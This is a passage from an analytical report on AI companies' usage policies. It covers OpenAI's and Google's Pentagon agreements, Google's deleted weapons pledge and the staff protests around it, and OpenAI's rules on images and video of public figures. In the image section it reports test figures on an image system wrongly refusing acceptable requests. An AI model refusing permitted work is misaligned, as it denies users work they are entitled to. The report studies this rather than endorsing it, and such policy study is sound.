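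OpenAI and the department amended the surveillance terms on 2 March, three days after the deal. The new wording prohibits intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

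Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on running the models in its own cloud, keeping full control of the safety stack and involving staff with security clearances. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not permit. That restriction is a real obstacle to a drone that must keep working without a connection, but it would not prevent an officer from asking a model in the cloud to rank targets.

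The released papers show only part of these arrangements. An amendment dated 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The papers released on Google's and xAI's agreements contain no such section.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, also found a disputed clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a version of the contract labelled P00003. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with that label. OpenAI says the department included the clause in an early draft and that OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the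 statement hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. It remains unclear which version is final. But by OpenAI's own account, the department proposed the clause, so at least one customer asked the company to make its model refuse less.

### Limits set by law and limits set by a company

If OpenAI's contract bans using its models to direct autonomous weapons only where department policy requires human control, the department can remove the restriction by rewriting its own policy, without asking OpenAI. For example, a future directive could let a swarm of drones pick and attack targets without a person's approval. A contract that banned all such use would still prohibit OpenAI's models from directing the drones.

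OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* objects that contract law does not usually work this way. The published wording only weakly supports OpenAI. It cites a directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but that sentence is about testing. The ban itself refers to law, regulation and department policy without a date. The years in titles such as "National Security Act of 1947" identify a statute and do not exclude later amendments. OpenAI has not published the full contract, as Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* notes, and another clause could settle the point in its favour.

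Even a legal standard fixed at signing forbids only what was already illegal at that time. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that US law has permitted, or officials have believed it permitted, surveillance on an enormous scale. For a decade the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under one provision of surveillance law. Agencies now buy large datasets from commercial brokers. The executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for those purchases, and no independent court has ruled on them, so in practice the government's own lawyers decide in private whether such purchases are lawful.

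The March amendment bans the deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data, which appears to go further than existing law. Laperruque is concerned about the words "deliberate" and "intentionally", because agencies usually describe the Americans in such datasets as incidental. He cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military obtained the movements of almost a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. The government has also long held that searching data it already has is not "surveillance". He considers the exclusion of the NSA meaningful but asks what would stop it from sending requests through another part of the department.

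Tying limits to law has some advantages. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks its terms, so the company can help enforce the department's legal duties. It also argues that elected governments, rather than a few private firms, should decide how a democracy uses force. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may prefer the law as a standard. But then the company should not present the result as an absolute limit of its own. Jeremy Lewin, a US official, described the terms as a compromise that "references certain existing legal authorities", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. His description is closer to the published contract than OpenAI's three limits are.

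### The national security principles

OpenAI's national security principles of July 2026 cover its work with armed forces, intelligence agencies and the police. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped draft them, and they apply to the existing agreement with the Department of War. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions or uses of force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or official oversight.

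Parts of the principles go beyond a promise to obey the law. For example, OpenAI will not support domestic uses that infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them. Other parts are looser than the limits announced in February. A system can meet the requirement for human judgment without a human decision on every action, as long as people decide in advance what type of target it may engage, where, and for how long. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed" but calls for closer scrutiny. The principles also permit offensive operations in some cases, because OpenAI thinks the difference between offence and defence depends too much on context to serve as the dividing line.

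These positions are hard to reconcile with a usage policy that bans the "use" of weapons, including conventional ones. An army that asks a model to help choose targets is using it for weapons in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The general exceptions clause of November 2026 offers a way to resolve the conflict, since the policy can keep its ban while approved partners work under the principles. But outsiders may not learn how OpenAI decides particular cases. OpenAI compares its decisions to case law, in which each decision guides the next, but it commits to sharing these precedents only "with the company". *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes a programme that OpenAI started in August to train the public bodies that oversee national security agencies. The programme may help those bodies question the agencies, but it does not commit OpenAI to publishing its own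 decisions.

### How far "dropped" and how far "narrowed"

OpenAI dropped its written ban on military use in January 2024, and for more than 21 months its published policy had nothing of the same scope. This was a removal because "military and warfare" covered a great deal of work that involves no weapon, though it would be a narrowing if the old list of banned uses were read as a single rule. Read plainly, the policy barred an army clerk from using ChatGPT for a supply report on 9 January 2024 but allowed it two days later.

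Since October 2025 the policy has again restricted military work, allowing it only with OpenAI's approval. For an army without that approval, the rule is now about as strict as it was in 2023, and it also covers intelligence agencies and the police. OpenAI never dropped its written ban on weapons and widened it twice, first to cover their use and then their procurement.

In practice, OpenAI no longer bans military use by the US armed forces or by allies it accepts. It has also narrowed its weapons ban. It has worked on a system for shooting down drones, and its principles don't rule out targeting or offensive operations. Outsiders can't tell how far the ban has narrowed, because the relevant contract sections and products are secret.

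The better-rules explanation fits the approval requirement quite well, since the requirement allows a DARPA security tool and excludes an unknown militia. But it fits the order of events badly, because OpenAI removed the ban first, then partnered with Anduril and signed the $200 million contract, and only afterwards wrote the more precise rule. The government explanation fits the order better, because OpenAI itself cited discussions about national security work as a reason for the edit.

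Outside pressure tightened the rules once, in March 2026. OpenAI had published its contract wording, critics found the gap on purchased data within days, and the company went back to the department for stronger terms. By contrast, OpenAI did not announce its January 2024 policy change, which was already in force when The Intercept compared the old and new texts.

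## Competition, staff or government: Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

From June 2018 to February 2025, Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance. No law required the promise, and it did not bind Google's customers. Google made it after thousands of its employees objected to a military contract.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in military drone video. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google won a contract for it in September 2017 and tried to conceal its role by working through a contractor in Virginia. Reporters exposed the arrangement in March 2018. Google's executives played it down as a $9 million contract, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

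Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". By early April at least 3,100 had signed, just under 5% of the workforce, according to Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018). They also argued that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon made the contract no less risky for Google, whose history, motto ("Don't Be Evil") and billions of users set it apart (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). More than 4,000 people eventually signed and at least a dozen resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

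On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Companies rarely explain their motives so directly, though this account reached the press through three unnamed sources. Google still finished the contract, and it did not rule out other military work on AI. It published its principles on 7 June.

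### What the pledge allowed

Google listed four "AI applications we will not pursue":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

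The second line ruled out a missile's guidance system. It was much less clear about a program that finds trucks in drone footage, because the program's principal purpose is to recognise trucks, even if an officer later orders a strike on one. On that reading, Google could have kept Maven. But a Google representative told The Verge, in a report that TechYes reproduces, that the company would probably have declined Maven under the new principles because it came too close to the line, although the work was for "non-offensive purposes".

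Google never said which surveillance norms it meant. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the United States was rewriting many international norms. If several democracies collect phone records in bulk, a lawyer could argue that the practice has become an accepted norm.

In the same text, Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Google's *AI Principles*, another official copy of the text, contained the line "this list may evolve".

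At first Google applied the pledge more strictly than its wording required. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract called for, so the pledge may not have been decisive. The withdrawal is still the clearest case of Google losing business because of the pledge.

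Google's later contracts were harder to reconcile with the pledge. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement to provide cloud services to Israel. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that its terms stop either company from denying service to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. But Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and its main weapons manufacturers. If Google can't deny service to the military, it has little means of enforcing limits on how the military uses its products. In December 2022 Google and three competitors also won shares of a Pentagon cloud contract worth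 up to $9 billion. The pledge was still formally in force, but it's doubtful that Google was applying it as it had in 2018.

### The new text of 4 February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted all four lines. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change. They replaced the old principles with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

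Google did not replace its pledge on weapons and surveillance, so it counts as dropped under the definition used here. Hassabis and Manyika pointed out that Google's product policies and terms of use still prohibited some uses, such as illegal ones. But Klyman had found no explicit ban on weapons-related content in Google's usage policy in April 2024.

The other two lines survive in part. Google still promises to assess whether the benefits of a project substantially outweigh its risks. It also promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms that fit "user goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", wording that ConductAtlas recorded again in September 2026. The old fourth line ruled out projects whose purpose broke those principles. The new sentence commits Google to a process, and lists the principles alongside the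 user's goals without settling which comes first when they conflict, as they would if an interior ministry wanted to track dissidents. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", on the grounds that the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 text did include that test, but its bans on weapons and surveillance did not depend on it, and Google has removed them. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company in 2026, objects in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Some critics overstated the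 old pledge. Human Rights Watch (2025), for example, described it as ruling out AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, but Google had ruled out only surveillance that violated accepted norms.

Hassabis and Manyika gave three reasons for the revision. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks that companies could follow. And amid global competition for AI leadership, they wrote, "democracies should lead in AI development", and companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

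The third reason supports working with governments, which the old principles already allowed. It is a much weaker reason for Google to stop promising to avoid surveillance that violates international norms, since a democracy guided by human rights should have little need for such surveillance. Turner similarly argues that Google could fully accept the argument about democracies and still choose which military uses to supply. Ten days after the change, in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis warned of "nations competing" if governments failed to cooperate on AI.

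### Competition

Google has not published an account of how it decided to change the pledge in 2025. The old and new texts, the date of the change and the two executives' public reasons are documented. Any other explanation is an inference, mostly from the order of events.

By that date several rivals had already become more open to defence work. OpenAI had removed its ban on military use in January 2024 and begun working with Anduril that December, and Anthropic had been making exceptions for selected government agencies since mid-2024.

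Meta's usage policy for its Llama models, which are free to download, banned military and warfare uses, nuclear industries and espionage. On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US agencies working on defence and national security could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using it to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Meta extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ban stayed in the policy for everyone else, so the change is an exception for users Meta approves.

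Clegg argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models succeeded over Chinese ones. Hassabis and Manyika made a similar argument about democracies three months later. Days before Clegg's announcement, news had broken that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta had not authorised this but could do little about it, because anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without Meta's help. Its ban had therefore mainly kept out users willing to obey it, including American contractors.

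The dates fit the idea that Google followed its competitors, but Google already faced competition in 2018, when it gave up Maven while Microsoft and Amazon were selling to the Pentagon. Google also went further than competition required. OpenAI had kept a written ban on weapons, and Meta had kept its military ban with an exception for chosen governments. Google could have copied either policy and still won much the same business.

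The contracts were also small relative to revenue. Google hoped to earn $250 million a year from Maven, about 0.2% of its parent company Alphabet's 2017 revenue. The $10 billion cloud contract would have averaged at most $1 billion a year, or about 0.7% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. Both are below the 1% threshold used earlier in this report to test for usefulness pressure. Google may have cared more about its position in a growing market than about any single contract, but that is harder to measure.

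### Government

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, and Google changed its principles 15 days later. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023, was asked in April 2025 why the company had changed them. He said he had no inside information but could speculate that Google was "worried about being ill-treated by the current administration" if it refused to make weapons.

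Google had reason to worry because a federal judge had ruled in August 2024 that it held an illegal monopoly in search, and the new administration's Justice Department would argue for the remedy. When Turner later tried to convince senior colleagues that Google would give in to the Pentagon, he cited the company's exposure to monopoly cases and its large share of government contracts.

The timing alone doesn't establish why Google changed its principles, because an inauguration, a competitor's new defence partnership and lower-than-forecast earnings all came within about two months. Alphabet reported those earnings just after the announcement (Kollewe, 2025, *Google owner drops pledge not to use AI for making weapons*). Google announced the change 15 days after the inauguration, together with its annual report on responsible AI and a revised safety framework. A large company seldom rewrites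 its principles that quickly, so the work probably began before the inauguration, perhaps after the November election or earlier.

Military demand also predates Trump's return, as Nimbus and the 2022 cloud contract show. Google had met much of it without touching the pledge.

The evidence of government pressure is much stronger for what Google did a year later. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. In February it threatened Anthropic with a supply-chain designation for refusing, and then carried out the threat. Google signed in April. No comparable demand from before February 2025 has become public.

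### The Pentagon agreements

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google. In February 2026 Turner quoted reporting to colleagues that, for unclassified work, Google had already accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and removed some restrictions built into its models.

That same month Google turned down a weapons project, a year after deleting its promise to refuse such work. It had submitted one of the successful proposals in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It withdrew on 11 February, officially for lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg referred to an internal ethics review before the decision. Google's reviewers evidently still object to some military work, but outsiders learned of this from leaked records and have no published rule to hold the company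 to.

The larger agreement followed on 27 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google amended its existing Pentagon contract and provided access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other software send them requests. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays that the Pentagon can use the models for "any lawful government purpose", and adds that classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting, among other things. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

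Google has not published the contract. In the reported wording, the parties agree that the system is not intended for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. The reported terms also give Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and require it to help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks.

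Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads Google's terms as requiring the company to help loosen a filter if the government's lawyers consider the blocked use lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). On that reading, the requirement could apply to a filter that stops Gemini, Google's main AI model, from ranking people by how likely they are to join a protest. Bullock said that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance and that Google's did not, but he cautioned that unpublished clauses in OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, considered Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the evidence available.

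The agreement also weakens the principles that Google adopted in 2025. Google promised to weigh the benefits of specific work against its risks, but, as Turner points out, it can't do this if the customer doesn't have to reveal what the work is. A model on a classified network may serve both a hospital's supply office and a targeting cell, and Google probably wouldn't learn of either use. Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

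The old pledge might not have prevented the deal, because Google's lawyers could have argued that Gemini's principal purpose is to answer questions and write text, regardless of how soldiers used the answers. But Google had also said in 2018 that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons", and employees could have quoted that statement to Pichai. By April 2026 Google no longer had a published promise of that kind.

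### Staff power from 2018 to 2026

Workers who can resign or embarrass their employer are a form of outside backing for a pledge, because management does not control them. If Google kept its pledge because of its workers, it should have become more likely to drop the pledge as they lost power.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | More than 4,000 | Close to 600 before the deal, around 1,000 a week later |
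| Share of the workforce | About 6% | About 0.5% |
| How most staff learned of the contract | From the press, six months after Google won it | From the press, within about a day |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | The agreement stands |

The two letters aren't fully comparable. Alphabet had more than 180,000 employees by 2026, many of whom had nothing to do with AI, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know the letter existed. The 2026 signers also asked for more. They wanted Google to reject all classified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and even Turner, who signed, thought that was the wrong limit. Some employees may also have come to accept military work.

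Still, there were signs that employees had lost bargaining power well before February 2025. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 it fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against Nimbus. Weaker bargaining power can explain why Google could delete the pledge without a revolt like the one in 2018, but explaining why Google wanted to delete it requires one of the other causes.

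The 2018 protest still affected Google's relations with the Pentagon after the pledge ended. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract under pressure from staff. Several Google researchers had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which revived the worry that the company might back out again. The contract gives Google no veto, which addresses that worry, although nobody has shown that officials demanded this for that reason.

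Turner thought that a hundred departing engineers would not sway the company but that one irreplaceable person might. He wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits and an internal review body, and hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would press for it. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he also signed the brief for Anthropic. He did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body, and Google signed. Dean left in August 2026 to found a company, and no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon. He had not threatened to resign in March, so his case is a weak test of Turner's theory. Fortune (2026) reported that delayed models, high-profile exits and a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" had shaken confidence inside DeepMind.

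Others left explicitly over the contracts. A director responsible for Android platform security, whom Turner identifies as René Mayrhofer, announced his departure with the words quoted in the title of Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, resigned in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC found several more who had resigned or were preparing to. Google kept the agreement, but it made a concession on employment terms after Liguori published her contract, which barred staff from disparaging DeepMind for life. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses retroactively.

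Google DeepMind staff in Britain have voted to unionize. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported in May that their union would be the first at a leading AI laboratory. According to Gizmodo, their main demand is that Google commit to not developing weapons or surveillance technology that could violate human rights. That commitment would restore much of what the company deleted in 2025. The staff also want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds.

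After talks failed, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) gives the number of eligible employees as about 1,000, and Steinhorn gives it as 1,200. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. A vote in favour would give staff a formal place in negotiations for the first time, but DeepMind's management argues that these could cover only matters such as hours and holiday pay, which would exclude its military contracts.

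## From a ban to an opt-out: AI images of public figures

Google's staff objected to work that would mostly affect strangers. When OpenAI loosened its rule on images of public figures, the people affected could see the results and complain themselves. Some of them got OpenAI to tighten its rules within weeks, but OpenAI never restored the general ban.

### The rule of 25 March 2025

DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier series of image generators, had filters meant to block every picture of a public figure. They applied to a teacher who wanted a picture of Angela Merkel for a history worksheet as well as to a troll who wanted one of her robbing a bank.

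On 25 March 2025 OpenAI built a new image generator into GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator's risks and safeguards, including a new rule that users can create pictures of adult public figures unless those figures opt out. OpenAI said the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

OpenAI kept filters meant to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18, erotic content, and violent or hateful imagery that breaks its policies. The chat model can refuse a request, a filter can block the prompt, and a separate AI model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

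A damaging fake, such as a picture of a senator accepting an envelope of cash, may contain no nudity, gore or hate symbols. DALL-E's ban would have covered that picture because the senator is a public figure. Under the new rule, OpenAI relies much more on users to obey its policies against deception.

The same launch loosened other rules. Users may create swastikas and other hate symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context, as long as the picture doesn't clearly praise extremists. Before it, ChatGPT refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian. OpenAI's Joanne Jang thought these refusals wrongly implied that the traits were offensive.

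OpenAI was more cautious about artists. It made its image generator refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, because the ability to imitate artists had raised concerns in the creative community. Unlike public figures, who had to fill in a form to opt out, living artists therefore got some protection by default.

### The case for an opt-out and the case against

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang argues that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create, partly because they are bad at guessing what people will do with a new tool. She also distrusts the way companies weigh harm. Her team would ask whether better memes were worth having if someone could use them to hurt people, and she thinks this question undervalues small everyday pleasures by weighing them against a hypothetical worst case. Like Klyman, she worries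 about the good uses that a ban prevents.

She concluded that OpenAI should try to prevent specific harms, allow more of everything else, and adjust its rules as it learned. Another problem with banning images of public figures was that someone at OpenAI had to decide who was important enough to count as one. She wrote that an opt-out list would let anyone the models could depict decide for themselves whether to allow it.

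OpenAI's tests give her some support. Outside testers tried to get forbidden pictures out of the system. With only the prompt and picture filters on, 4.5% of the results broke OpenAI's rules, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Letting the chat model refuse as well cut violations to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. On prompts modelled on real use, wrongful refusals stayed below 1% either way. The system card has no separate results for public figures, so we can't tell from these tests how many good pictures the old ban prevented or how many harmful ones the opt-out lets through.

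Her argument is strongest on physical traits, where the old refusals blocked harmless edits and could insult the person who asked. It is weaker on hate symbols, because OpenAI loosened that rule before it had finished the tools meant to make the change safe. She wrote that the company was still working on technical methods to identify and refuse harmful uses.

The main objection to an opt-out is that it protects only people who know about it. An April 2025 commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a flood of generated pictures of public figures and said Australia's politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or to be unaware that they could. On launch day, Willison (2025) had wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. The system cards for OpenAI's later image generators do not include the number who did.

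A mayor who has never used ChatGPT would have to learn that the opt-out form exists, then find and submit it, and it would not affect any other company's image generator. An opt-out can also protect powerful people too much. OpenAI wanted to allow political satire, but a president who submits the form can stop ChatGPT's users from generating any images of him.

The rule didn't apply equally to everyone either, although Jang wanted it to apply regardless of status. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), updated that July, offers the form to public figures. It also forbids users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. So a user can generate a picture of a senator by typing the senator's name, until the senator objects, but needs permission before editing an uploaded photograph of the senator, even though the two finished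 pictures could look the same.

### Sora 2

OpenAI did not extend the opt-out for living public figures to video. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social media app. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) states that the company blocked text requests for videos of public figures. Sora was supposed to show real people only if they had agreed through the "cameo" feature, which let users decide who could use their face and voice.

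OpenAI gave weaker protection to dead people and fictional characters. Sora's users could depict historical figures, who cannot consent. Studios had to ask OpenAI to leave out their copyrighted characters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. They could not exclude all their works with a single request, and they had to report the violations they found.

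The app had a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), an article on a University of North Carolina law journal's website. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In one, which PC Gamer describes, he makes monkey noises while delivering his "I have a dream" speech. In another, he fights Malcolm X. His daughter Bernice King complained that the app was using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, Fortune (2025) reported.

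On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him. In a statement quoted by CP24 (2025), OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but gave public figures and their families the final say. Other estates could also ask OpenAI to exclude a person. The company acted only after the estate asked it to, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

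OpenAI's policy fell short of that statement. If families should control how an app depicts their relatives, the app needs their permission before it makes the first video. OpenAI instead allowed videos of dead people until a representative objected. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami law review's website, points out that the company continued to allow depictions of celebrities as long as they were dead. The opt-out doesn't protect people who have no representative, such as a famous trade unionist who died in 1890 and left no estate.

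Relatives were also unhappy about having to deal with the videos at all. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, called them "a waste of time and energy" and said her father would not have wanted them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*.

Living actors had a different complaint, because OpenAI had promised to ask them first. During the invite-only launch, users generated the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent. Cranston went to SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that OpenAI apologised and agreed to strengthen its safeguards with the union and the large talent agencies.

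Their joint statement of 20 October, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), calls the videos of Cranston "unintentional generations". It also says that OpenAI had required consent from the start, which the system card confirms. The actors had therefore won better enforcement of an existing rule.

Studios won a change to the rule. According to NPR (2025), OpenAI said it would block well-known characters on Sora's public feed and remove existing videos that did not comply. Three weeks earlier, the characters' owners had been responsible for asking OpenAI to block them.

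### The likeness clause in the usage policy

In October 2025, OpenAI also added a clause to its usage policy that bans using a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI had posted the clause by 3 October, so it was not a response to the disputes over King and Cranston.

A user breaks this rule only if the person has not consented and the result could be mistaken for real. The rule allows a cartoon of a chancellor, for example, but prohibits a realistic image of the chancellor leaving a cancer clinic unless the chancellor agreed to it. OpenAI had described its policies more broadly in the Sora 2 system card, as banning any use of another person's likeness without permission.

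The clause requires advance consent for lifelike fakes, which is stricter than an opt-out. But it governs what users may do, whereas the opt-out limits what ChatGPT will draw. The generator may still produce the clinic photograph for a user who has no permission, and OpenAI would then have to notice and act against the account. The clause also doesn't specify who can consent for someone who has died.

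### Images and video in late 2026

The opt-out for still images is probably still in force. OpenAI released new image generators in April and September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* both warn that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, and class political and sexual deepfakes as violations of the usage policy. Neither mentions the opt-out or replaces it with another rule for public figures. The usage policy that took effect on 20 November kept the likeness clause word for word.

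| Person depicted | Still images in ChatGPT, late 2026 | Video in Sora before it closed in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Living adult public figure | Probably allowed until the person opts out; a fake that could pass for real needs consent | Blocked unless the person agreed through the consent feature |
| Dead public figure | No separate published rule | Allowed in late 2025 unless the estate objected |
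| Anyone in an uploaded photograph | Explicit consent required, under the guidance of July 2025 | Allowed from March 2026 if the user declared that the person had consented |

OpenAI's own tests suggest that its filters work well. In automated tests of Images 2.5 with political prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, such a picture got through 0.35% of the time for one version of the model and 0.71% for the other. The rate for Images 2.0 was 1.06%, though the differences were not statistically significant.

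NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures conveying false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). In a separate NewsGuard test, ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders (*Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, 2026).

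OpenAI counted pictures that its automated grader judged to violate its policies, while NewsGuard counted pictures that conveyed a falsehood, so the picture of the senator with the envelope of cash could pass OpenAI's test and fail NewsGuard's. If this difference explains much of the gap, the filters are working as OpenAI designed them, but the design misses many political fakes.

Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeats tests that the Brennan Center for Justice had run on six image generators in the spring, and finds real safety improvements at only one company.

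In October 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, OpenAI tightened its treatment of some political images. If a picture shows election interference or might discourage people from voting, ChatGPT is supposed to draw it as a cartoon so that nobody mistakes it for evidence. In *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) called this an intriguing attempt to protect free speech without seeming reckless, but not a very thick "layer of friction", to use OpenAI's phrase. Gizmodo illustrated the article with a ChatGPT image of someone destroying ballots. The measure applies only to these types of scenes, so it doesn't protect politicians shown in other settings.

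OpenAI's consent rule for video ended when Sora closed on 26 April 2026. In March, OpenAI was still blocking public figures who had not joined the consent feature, by then called "characters". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that its video policies were tighter than those for images because video was more realistic and had motion and sound. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to the amount of computing power Sora used. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* similarly describes Sora as one of several "side projects" that OpenAI cut because they needed too many servers, while xAI and Google continued with video. The closure is therefore not evidence that complaints about likeness drove OpenAI out of video, and the consent rule did not last long enough to count as one that held.

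### Who got the rules tightened

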